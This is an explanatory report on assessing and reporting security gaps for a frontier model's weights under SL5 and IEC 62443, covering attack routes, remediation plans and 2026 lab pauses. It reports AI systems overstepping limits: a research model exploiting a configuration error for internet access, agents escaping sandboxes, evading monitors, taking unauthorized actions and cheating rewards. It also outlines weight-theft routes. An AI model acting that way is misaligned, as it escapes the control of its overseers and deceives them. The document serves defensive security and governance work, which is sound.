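IEC 62443 is a series of security standards for industrial control systems, the equipment that runs factories and power stations. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Society of Automation (ISA) develop it together. ISAGCA's *Security Lifecycles in the ISA/IEC 62443 Series* (2020), from the ISA's cybersecurity alliance, defines three types of security level:

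- The **target level** is the security the owner wants for a particular installation, based on a risk assessment.
- The **capability level** is what a product can provide when someone integrates and configures it properly, without compensating measures.
- The **achieved level** is the security the installation has once it is running.

The owner then checks whether the achieved level is at least as high as the target, as Microchip's *The ISA/IEC 62443 Approach to Security* describes. The capability level helps explain a shortfall. If a product's capability is below the target, better configuration won't be enough. If its capability is high enough but the achieved level is too low, the fault is in how the product is installed or run. A developer can also compare capability with the target before buying anything. For M's accelerators, this already shows a gap.

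IEC describes the level of each zone (a group of assets with similar security needs) as seven numbers, covering identification, use control, system integrity, confidentiality, restricted data flow, response to events, and availability. One of its examples is (3, 3, 3, 1, 2, 1, 3), for a zone where confidentiality matters little. Suppose the owner sets this as the target and achieves (3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 3, 2). The owner has to compare the two sets number by number. The achieved average is 2.7, above the target's 2.3, but the zone fails because its availability is 2 and the owner requires 3.

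The IEC levels also use the abbreviation SL, but they are not RAND's levels:

| Level | Attacker in IEC 62443 | Attacker in RAND's scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental violation | Amateurs, and experienced hackers attacking at random |
| 2 | Simple means, few resources, generic skills, low motivation | Professional hackers looking for an easy opportunity |
| 3 | Sophisticated means, moderate resources and motivation, skills specific to industrial systems | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
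| 4 | As level 3, but with extended resources and high motivation | Leading state-backed groups on ordinary operations |
| 5 | (no such level) | The most capable states on their top priorities |

The IEC descriptions don't give budgets or numbers of people. "Extended resources" could describe RAND's OC4 or OC5, although OC5's budget is a hundred times larger. A certificate for SL4 under IEC 62443 is therefore not evidence of SL4 in RAND's sense, let alone SL5. The two scales are easy to confuse at a data centre, where industrial controllers may run the cooling and power.

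### Five kinds of gap

The work needed to close a gap depends on its cause.

| Kind of gap | Example | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nobody destroys discarded disks | An owner, a budget and a date for putting the control in place |
| Partly implemented | A rack reduces radio signals by 80 decibels, but the target is 100 | Finding out what the missing part exposes, then completing it |
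| Implemented but untested | Encryption devices protect the link between sites, but nobody has tried to bypass them | A test, with the control counted as unmet until it passes |
| Impossible with available products | No accelerator on the market fully isolates its own memory | A contract with a supplier, and a compensating control or a restriction on use in the meantime |
| Dependent on government powers | The company can't check recruits against intelligence files | A request for government help, limits on what any one person can do, and a decision about the remaining risk |

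A partly implemented control may provide much less protection than its description suggests. For example, a rack that provides 80 decibels of attenuation when 100 are required lets out 100 times as much signal power as the target allows, because decibels are logarithmic.

Untested controls deserve early attention because some will fail. A test may take only a week, but if it finds a leak in the shielding, the repair could take months. A developer that leaves all its tests until just before opening has no time for repairs.

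Some gaps that depend on products have more predictable lead times than others. A developer with a contract for accelerators can plan around the supplier's delivery date. But reliable screening of outside data needs research breakthroughs that Thiergart and colleagues are not sure will come, so the developer should enter "unknown" as the lead time for that gap.

The developer can't set a date for closing gaps that depend on government powers either. Some risk will remain even after it has limited what each employee can do. Kressel and colleagues call this residual risk, and say that organisations must accept, transfer or ignore it, or manage it in some other way, such as insurance. Insurance might repay the cost of training M, but it wouldn't get the weights back from a foreign state. For SL5, usually the realistic choices are that a senior official accepts the risk or the developer doesn't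 run the model.

One control can have several kinds of gap. Suppose the developer has interviewed only half the staff who need the strictest screening, and has no access to intelligence files on any of them. It should record these as separate gaps, because it can finish the interviews without waiting for the government.

### An example with ten controls

Suppose M needed only ten controls and the assessor has shown that eight of them work. A real list would be far longer.

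| Required control | Finding | Time to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3(2): two people approve any copying or alteration of the weights | Works | |
| CM-7(5): only approved software runs in the Weight Enclave | Works | |
| SC-7: no outside network connections | Works | |
| SC-8(1): encryption between sites | Works | |
| SC-15(3): no wireless devices, cameras or microphones in Red Zones | Works | |
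| PE-2(3): escorts, and two authorised people present at all times | Works | |
| PE-3(8): interlocking doors | Works | |
| PE-19(1): shielding against radio emissions | Works | |
| SC-7(10): outbound bandwidth limit | Absent | 4 months, including tests |
| SC-49: accelerators with isolated memory | Impossible with available products | 24 months to obtain, then 3 to test |

The developer is 80 percent ready by a simple count of controls. To find out what the two gaps expose, the assessor traces how an attacker could use them.

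Suppose a state altered a server's firmware before delivery and so controls the server once it is inside the enclave. Because the accelerators don't isolate their memory, the server can read M's weights while M is running. It sends them to a machine on the wider isolated network, which doesn't limit transfer speed, and an accomplice copies them onto a pocket-sized drive. The doors and the rule that two people must be present make the accomplice's job harder, but neither prevents someone from leaving with a small drive. The approval rule doesn't help because the server copies the weights without requesting approval.

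The same server could save the weights to its own disk for a technician to remove later. To a colleague watching, this would look like a routine disk replacement. The server could also alter the weights in the accelerators' memory without taking anything out.

| Attack route | Today | After 4 months | After 27 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the weights from storage with one stolen password | Blocked by dual authorization | Blocked | Blocked |
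| Read the weights from accelerator memory and send them over the network | **Open** | Blocked by the outbound limit | Blocked |
| Read the weights from accelerator memory and save them on a disk that a technician removes | **Open** | **Open** | Blocked by memory isolation |
| Alter the weights in accelerator memory | **Open** | **Open** | Blocked by memory isolation |

The developer can install the outbound limit while it waits for the accelerators, so the time to readiness is the longer of the two jobs:

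max(4, 24 + 3) = 27 months

This is a minimum because it assumes that the developer orders the accelerators today, that they arrive on time and that they pass their tests on the first attempt. If the developer orders them in October 2026, it will be ready in January 2029 at the earliest.

The developer therefore does not meet the SL5 Task Force's goal of being able to activate SL5 within six months. Six months from now it will have nine of the ten controls, and two routes will still be open. It would meet the goal only 21 months after placing the order, when six months of work would remain.

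### Percentage, weakest control or open routes

People who have to make decisions about M will want a short summary of the comparison. NIST's guide suggests several scales for rating a single outcome, including 1 to 5 and red, yellow and green, but it has no formula for an overall score. Three common summaries give quite different impressions of the example:

| Summary | Today | After 4 months | After 27 months |
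|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage of controls that work | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Weakest control | Missing | Missing | Works |
| Listed attack routes still open | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The percentage of controls met is easy to calculate, and anyone can check it. It also shows progress, so a security team with hundreds of controls to finish can use it to see which department is falling behind.

However, the score is a misleading measure of protection because it treats every control as equally important. It is also easy to inflate. By adding ten easy controls and meeting them all, the developer could raise its score from 80 to 90 percent (18 out of 20) without closing a single route.

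Giving important controls more weight only partly solves this. If the two missing controls counted three times as much as the others, the score would be 8 out of 14, or 57 percent. That score is lower, but it depends on weights that someone had to choose, and easy controls could still raise it.

Rating readiness by the weakest control better reflects how attackers think, since they look for the easiest way in. Adding easy controls can't raise the rating, and a board that sees a rating of "missing" is unlikely to conclude that the job is nearly done.

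However, this summary does not account for how controls support each other. For example, a weak lock matters less if there is a guarded door behind it. The summary also hides progress, since the result for M is "missing" both before and after the developer installs the outbound limit. Finally, it needs a scale that can compare very different things. Under a strict rule, being a week late in renewing staff access agreements might count as the same kind of failure as having no outbound limit.

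**The attack routes still open** come closest to what the board needs to know, which is how someone could steal or alter M. They show that the outbound limit helps at four months, and why it isn't enough. In SAFE-AI, Kressel and colleagues use a related method, tracing each threat to the controls that address it in a system's environment, AI platform, model and data.

The main weakness of this summary is that it includes only the routes the assessor thought of. RAND's 38 attack vectors are a reasonable checklist, but an OC5 attacker may know methods that aren't public, so closing every listed route doesn't show that no route is open. The number of routes is also somewhat arbitrary, because an assessor could split the disk route in two according to who removes the disk. The list would be very useful to a spy, so the developer should restrict who sees it.

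An assessor also needs to record how well controls block each route. Kressel and colleagues require an organisation to address each risk in at least one part of the system, but RAND's benchmark for SL5 calls for eight independent layers of security. If only one control blocks a route, the route opens as soon as that control fails.

Open routes are the best main summary for SL5, as long as the assessor names each one and gives a date for closing it. The percentage is still useful to the team doing the work. The weakest control is most informative when controls don't overlap, for example when every site that stores the weights needs its own outbound limit.

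### Which gaps to close first

NIST's guide says each item in an action plan should have an action, a priority, an owner, a deadline and the resources it needs. It leaves the choice of priorities to the organisation. When setting priorities for SL5, the developer should consider the threat each missing control would counter, how long the control takes to put in place, and which other work depends on it.

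The outbound limit would block one route in four months. The accelerators, with their isolated memory, would block three routes but have no effect for more than two years. A ranking based only on threat would leave out this difference in timing and put the accelerators first.

Lead time determines the latest date the developer can start. To reach SL5 by 1 January 2030, it has to order the accelerators by 1 October 2027 and start on the outbound limit by 1 September 2029. If it ranked the work only by these dates, it could leave the network route open for years before starting on the limit.

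It makes sense to start both now, because the accelerators determine when M can reach SL5 and the limit reduces risk soonest. If one small team must do both, it should negotiate the accelerator order first and build the limit while it waits for delivery. If it finished the limit before ordering the accelerators, M wouldn't be ready for 31 months.

Dependencies can make an apparently minor gap urgent. Suppose the accelerator testers need security screening that takes eight months. If the screening starts by month 16, it will finish by the time the accelerators arrive in month 24. If it starts only at delivery, readiness slips to 24 + 8 + 3 = 35 months. A ranking by threat would put the screening near the bottom because it doesn't block any of the listed routes.

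The developer should therefore chart which remaining tasks have to wait for others. The longest chain of tasks determines the completion date. Work on other chains won't bring that date forward, but it may still deserve priority if it closes a route early.

### When a compensating control closes a gap

IEC 62443 accepts compensating controls largely because factories keep equipment for a long time. ISAGCA's *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems* notes that a control system can outlive its supplier's support, so older systems may be unable to meet every requirement. In such cases, IEC lets the owner reach a security level by other means. ISAGCA's examples include a firewall in front of equipment with vulnerable communication methods, and a procedure for scanning removable drives before anyone connects them to a machine that can't block malicious software.

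The SL5 draft also relies on compensating controls in places. For example, an employee may have provisional access before screening is complete, but only with compensating controls that a separate document specifies.

IEC's overview doesn't explain how to judge whether a substitute is good enough. The following conditions are a working test for SL5, not a published standard:

- The substitute blocks every route that the missing control would have blocked, against the same class of attacker.
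- It doesn't rely on the missing control, and the attack that it is meant to stop can't disable it.
- It isn't already on the list of required controls, since the developer would then be counting it twice.
- The assessor has tested it as thoroughly as the original control would have required.
- A named official has accepted any difference in protection and set a date for reviewing the decision.

The outbound limit can't compensate for M's missing accelerators because it is already a required control and does nothing about the disk route or the alteration of weights.

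Servers without disks would be a better substitute. They would load approved software over the enclave's internal network each time they started, and two people would watch the destruction of any part that left a rack. No part a technician could remove would then be able to hold a terabyte of weights. If the developer could install and test this arrangement in five months, it would close the disk route well before the accelerators arrived. Together with the outbound limit, it would block all the listed theft routes within six months.

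The server could still alter the weights. The developer might rerun a sample of M's work on equipment from another supplier and compare the answers. This would probably reveal a crude change but not a backdoor triggered by a rare phrase, which the sample is unlikely to contain.

The substitutes therefore close part of the SC-49 gap, and the developer should record the rest as open. If it marked the whole control as met, its percentage would reach 100 in month five while a state could still alter M. The scope statement covers alteration as well as theft, so M would still be at least 27 months from readiness. The developer could remove alteration from the scope, but that would narrow its claim about M's security, and anyone relying on the original claim would need to know.

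## Reporting the gaps and deciding what follows

The imaginary developer has compared M's controls with the required ones and found two missing controls and three open attack routes. Someone now has to decide whether M may run, and that person probably won't read all the assessor's notes. A gap report gives them what they need to decide and lets someone else check the decision a year later.

### What the report contains

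The first page identifies what the assessor examined and the standard they applied. For M it might read:

> This assessment covers M and its fine-tuned and distilled versions, working as a research agent on the isolated network at sites A and B (scope statement of 1 October 2026). The target autonomy level is Level 3 on Reavis's scale. The attackers considered are OC5 for theft or alteration of the weights, OC3 for theft of insights, and M itself as a possible insider. The assessment used version 3 of the developer's control list, based on SL5 draft 0.1, and evidence collected from 12 to 23 October 2026. The oldest test result dates from 2 September. Two required controls are missing and three routes to the weights are open, so M does not meet SL5.

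The version of the control set matters because M could have fewer gaps in its next report if a later SL5 draft drops a requirement, even though nobody has improved its security.

The report then describes each gap, with its consequence, owner, deadline and interim measure. It should describe the consequence in terms of what an attacker could do. "SC-49 not satisfied" means little to most board members, but they will understand that someone who controls a server can copy M while it runs. The owner should be a named person rather than a department, so that someone is accountable for meeting the deadline. If any risk remains, the report names the official who accepted it.

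### The plan of action and milestones

US federal agencies record their gaps in a plan of action and milestones. The Office of Management and Budget set out the format in 2001, and NIST's catalogue now requires such a plan under CA-5, which is in all three security baselines. Each entry covers one weakness and gives the responsible office, the resources needed, the scheduled completion date, the milestones, any changes to them, how the agency found the weakness, and its status.

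Under the 2001 guidance, agencies keep the original dates and record changes separately, so a reader can see, for example, that a deadline has moved from March to September.

A senior official receives the plan along with the security plan and the assessment results, and may let the system operate while some entries are open. This is practical because most large systems have some weaknesses, but it is easy to abuse. If an owner postpones a deadline every quarter, the organisation is running a risk that nobody has formally accepted. An SL5 entry therefore also needs fields for the consequence, the interim measures and the accepted risk.

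This sample entry covers M's accelerators. The names are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Weakness | SC-49: the accelerators do not isolate their memory from the server |
| Found by | Independent assessment, 23 October 2026 |
| Consequence | An OC5 attacker who controls a server can copy or alter M's weights while M runs |
| Owner | J. Brandt, head of hardware |
| Resources | Purchase contract for new accelerators; two test engineers for three months |
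| Milestones | Sign the contract by 31 October 2026; take delivery by 31 October 2028; finish tests by 31 January 2029 |
| Scheduled completion | 31 January 2029 |
| Changes to dates | None |
| Interim measures | M stays off until the outbound limit (due 28 February 2027) and the servers without disks (due 31 March 2027) pass their tests. It then runs at Level 1 only, and staff rerun a sample of its work on another supplier's equipment. |
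| Accepted risk | Alteration of M's weights in accelerator memory, from 1 April 2027. L. Osei, chief executive, accepted this risk on 30 October 2026 and will review it every three months. |
| Status | Open |

The outbound limit has its own entry because it has a different owner and deadline. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI grouped its corrective plan under security and containment, monitoring, alignment, and incident response. Broad headings like these help readers find their way around a plan, but readers also need an owner and a date for each task to track the work.

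### Five possible decisions

The official can combine the middle three decisions in this table, and the conditions are a working rule, not a published standard.

| Decision | When it is appropriate | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the target level | Every required control works, or a tested substitute covers it, and no listed route is open | The changes that would end the approval |
| Approve a lower level | The missing controls limit the agent's actions, and all the controls for the lower level work | The setting that enforces the lower level, and who can change it |
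| Restrict users or tools | A particular tool or group of users creates the risk, and the agent can do useful work without it | A test showing that the agent can't regain the access another way |
| Add compensating controls | A substitute blocks the same routes against the same attacker | The test result, any remaining risk and a review date |
| Stop | A serious route stays open after the other measures, and no authorised official accepts the risk; or containment has failed and nobody yet knows why | The conditions for restarting |

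Lowering the autonomy level is a good response to gaps in the controls on an agent's actions. If the software that enforces approval of merges fails its test, the developer can run the research agent at Level 1 until someone fixes the software, provided the Level 1 approval gate works.

Lowering M's autonomy level does not prevent the theft of its weights, because a compromised server can read them whether or not the agent waits for approval. Restricting users doesn't help either. The developer therefore has to stop running M until the outbound limit and the diskless servers are ready. Until then, the developer takes the weights off the accelerators and keeps them encrypted in storage, where copying them requires two people's approval.

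From April 2027, altering the weights would be the only listed route still open. The sample entry allows M to run at Level 1 from then on, so that a researcher sees each command an altered M issues. This reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, since a researcher could approve code with a subtle flaw. The cautious alternative is to keep M off for another 22 months. The chief executive may reasonably choose either, but if M runs, the developer can't claim SL5 for it.

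The person who accepts the risk shouldn't be the person responsible for closing the gap. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. If the leaders overrule the group, the gap report should record the recommendation and the reason for rejecting it.

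### How OpenAI and Anthropic decided in 2026

After the July incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then examined each workload separately to decide which could resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

Astra led to a second set of restrictions. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in the model. It said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements for isolated testing, network and tool access, weight protection, encryption and monitoring.

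By 18 August, OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Many workloads had not yet moved to more secure environments, and safety and alignment work had priority. The new monitoring required roughly 20 percent as much computing as the inference it monitored. The company restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, after putting new requirements in place, but still held back some smaller experiments.

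This resembles a decision based on a gap report, because OpenAI compared each workload with a set of requirements and stopped those that fell short. But outsiders can't tell how demanding the requirements were or who checked the workloads against them. The company's three posts on Astra from August and September don't mention SL5.

OpenAI then restricted Astra's users and tools. In September it planned to offer the model widely but initially limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Accounts that looked risky would face stricter refusals, and a monitor could pause an agent's task. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got past the refusals, so the company was relying on its other safeguards to stop those.

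On 20 September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. Before resuming on 1 October, it had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws and misconfigurations, which the company said it had fixed. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company's conclusion that it found no route agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This does not rule out routes that are hard to exploit or that the monitors would notice. Monitors are useful only if someone can act quickly on an alert, and OpenAI has since built a "control room" that can halt further model output in research jobs within 35 seconds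 of a stop order.

METR and Redwood Research also found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but that the groups hadn't verified this. In a gap report, these entries would stay open until someone had verified the fixes.

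Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with stronger safeguards. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the AI commentator Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that this model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. He doubts that the extra measures would be enough when it mattered most. Organisations should therefore retest both their monitors and their sandboxes with each new model.

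In April, before the summer incidents, Anthropic made its first large pause of the year, freezing changes to its production reinforcement learning environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and reinstated them only once they were fixed. These were mainly training flaws, but the same procedure would also suit security gaps. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also reports that human reviewers had dismissed some of the monitors' warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use. Closing a gap should therefore require evidence that someone else can check.

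After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The company told Axios, in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), that the training pauses gave it time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes. It resumed different activities under different conditions:

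- Internal cyber evaluations resumed once a classifier could block escape attempts and high-risk tests had moved to stronger isolation.
- External evaluations resumed with a set of practices that include checking the sandbox before every evaluation.
- Most training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments still needed a manual review or an improved classifier.

Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work earlier in the year, and each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work. Such criteria are better than a fixed period, because a two-week pause ends even if the work isn't finished. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, similarly argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that laboratories should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. Axios added that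 nothing ensures they will, and a developer that sets its own exit criteria can also relax them.

### Who must be told

Inside the company, the gap report goes to the owners of the gaps, the official who accepts the risk and the board committee that oversees security. The landlord of site B needs to know about gaps in guarding or power supply, but not about the accelerators. If an agent has already affected outsiders, the company needs to tell them directly. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

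The law adds other recipients, mostly for incidents and published policies.

| Law or agreement | Date | Effect on security controls | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | Requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk and their physical infrastructure | Serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay |
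| EU code of practice | July 2025, voluntary | Signatories choose a security goal and the measures to meet it | Serious cybersecurity breaches, including stolen weights, within five days |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers publish their own framework and must follow it | Critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Similar to California | Within 72 hours |
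| Illinois SB 315 | In force from January 2027; audits from January 2028 | Similar, plus a yearly independent audit | Within 72 hours |
| White House accord | September 2026, voluntary | Internal controls, internal checks and an outside assessment | To a committee of the company's board |

The EU act is the only law in the table that directly requires a standard of security, but that standard is "adequate", which leaves much to interpretation. The code of practice gives companies a way to show that they comply. A signatory has to name the attackers it intends to stop, which makes its claim easier to assess, but it doesn't have to choose SL5.

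The American state laws mainly require disclosure. Illinois's law closely follows the definitions and structure of the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must publish a framework that covers cybersecurity, among other subjects, but they choose which controls to include.

Illinois adds an outside audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first of its kind in the United States. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. According to Greenberg Traurig, the auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as part of a shift from asking companies to document their risk management to requiring them to show that it works.

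The audit checks security controls only indirectly. It covers compliance with the act and the developer's "internal controls", which the act does not define. DLA Piper (2026) takes the term to mean how the developer implements its own framework. M's developer might therefore pass the audit with both SL5 gaps open if its framework promised only SL3, but the same gaps could count against it if the framework promised SL5. This gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. According to a summary by the reseller Carahsoft, penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

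Incident reporting has a larger omission. California counts theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a nation-state that quietly copied M might not trigger a report there. Illinois requires reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the limit is 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An open gap is not an incident under these laws, so M's developer wouldn't have to report its missing accelerators on that basis alone.

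The White House accord covers controls more directly but has no legal force. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside assessor and a board committee. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the commitments at length. They include preventing models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways, but don't mention theft of weights or publishing the assessor's findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't specify a common auditor or testing method.

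According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, complying with a federal requirement that is at least as strict can satisfy some duties under Illinois law. A voluntary accord imposes no requirements, so signing it presumably wouldn't count.

A developer's legal and internal lists of covered models may differ. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses legal thresholds for computing power, whereas its Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on them. A small distilled version of M could fall below a legal threshold and still need SL5 protection, so the gap report should use the developer's internal list.

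### How much to publish

M's full gap report would help a spy even more than the list of open attack routes, because it also says when each route should close and which substitutes are in use until then. But if nobody outside the company sees the findings, the developer can call itself secure and postpone the expensive work without having to explain why. Secrecy also protects less than it seems to against an OC5 attacker, who may already have an insider with access to the report.

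Illinois handles this conflict by having the developer publish a summary of the audit and a redacted copy of the report. The developer may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The state's attorney general and emergency agency also receive the redacted version, so the auditor may be the only outsider who sees everything. It therefore matters whether the developer redacts a finding because it would help a thief or because it is embarrassing. California addresses this for the documents its law requires. A developer that redacts one must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years.

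M's developer could give different readers different amounts of detail:

| Reader | What they receive |
|---|---|
| Board committee, assessor and the officials responsible for the gaps | The findings and plan entries they need, including attack routes |
| A government security agency | The full report, read on site so that no copy leaves |
| Customers and partners who depend on the system | The scope, the result, and any gap that affects their own security |
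| The public | The scope, attacker class, assessment dates and assessor; the number of serious gaps and overdue deadlines; and the decision |

The public version might say that M does not meet SL5, that it has two serious open gaps, neither overdue, and that it will stay off until April 2027. Readers could then challenge a false claim of SL5 without learning that the accelerators are the problem or that someone could carry the weights out on a disk. The assessor should sign a statement that the summary fairly reflects the full report, because the developer could otherwise describe a serious gap as a minor one.

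Some details become safe to publish later. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. It told Brotli's maintainers, who released updated versions and a public record of the flaw, and OpenAI then described it in October. M's developer could likewise publish the details of a gap after closing it and having an assessor confirm the repair. The developer can publish a hash of the full report now, so that when it releases the text, anyone can check that the report hasn't been changed.
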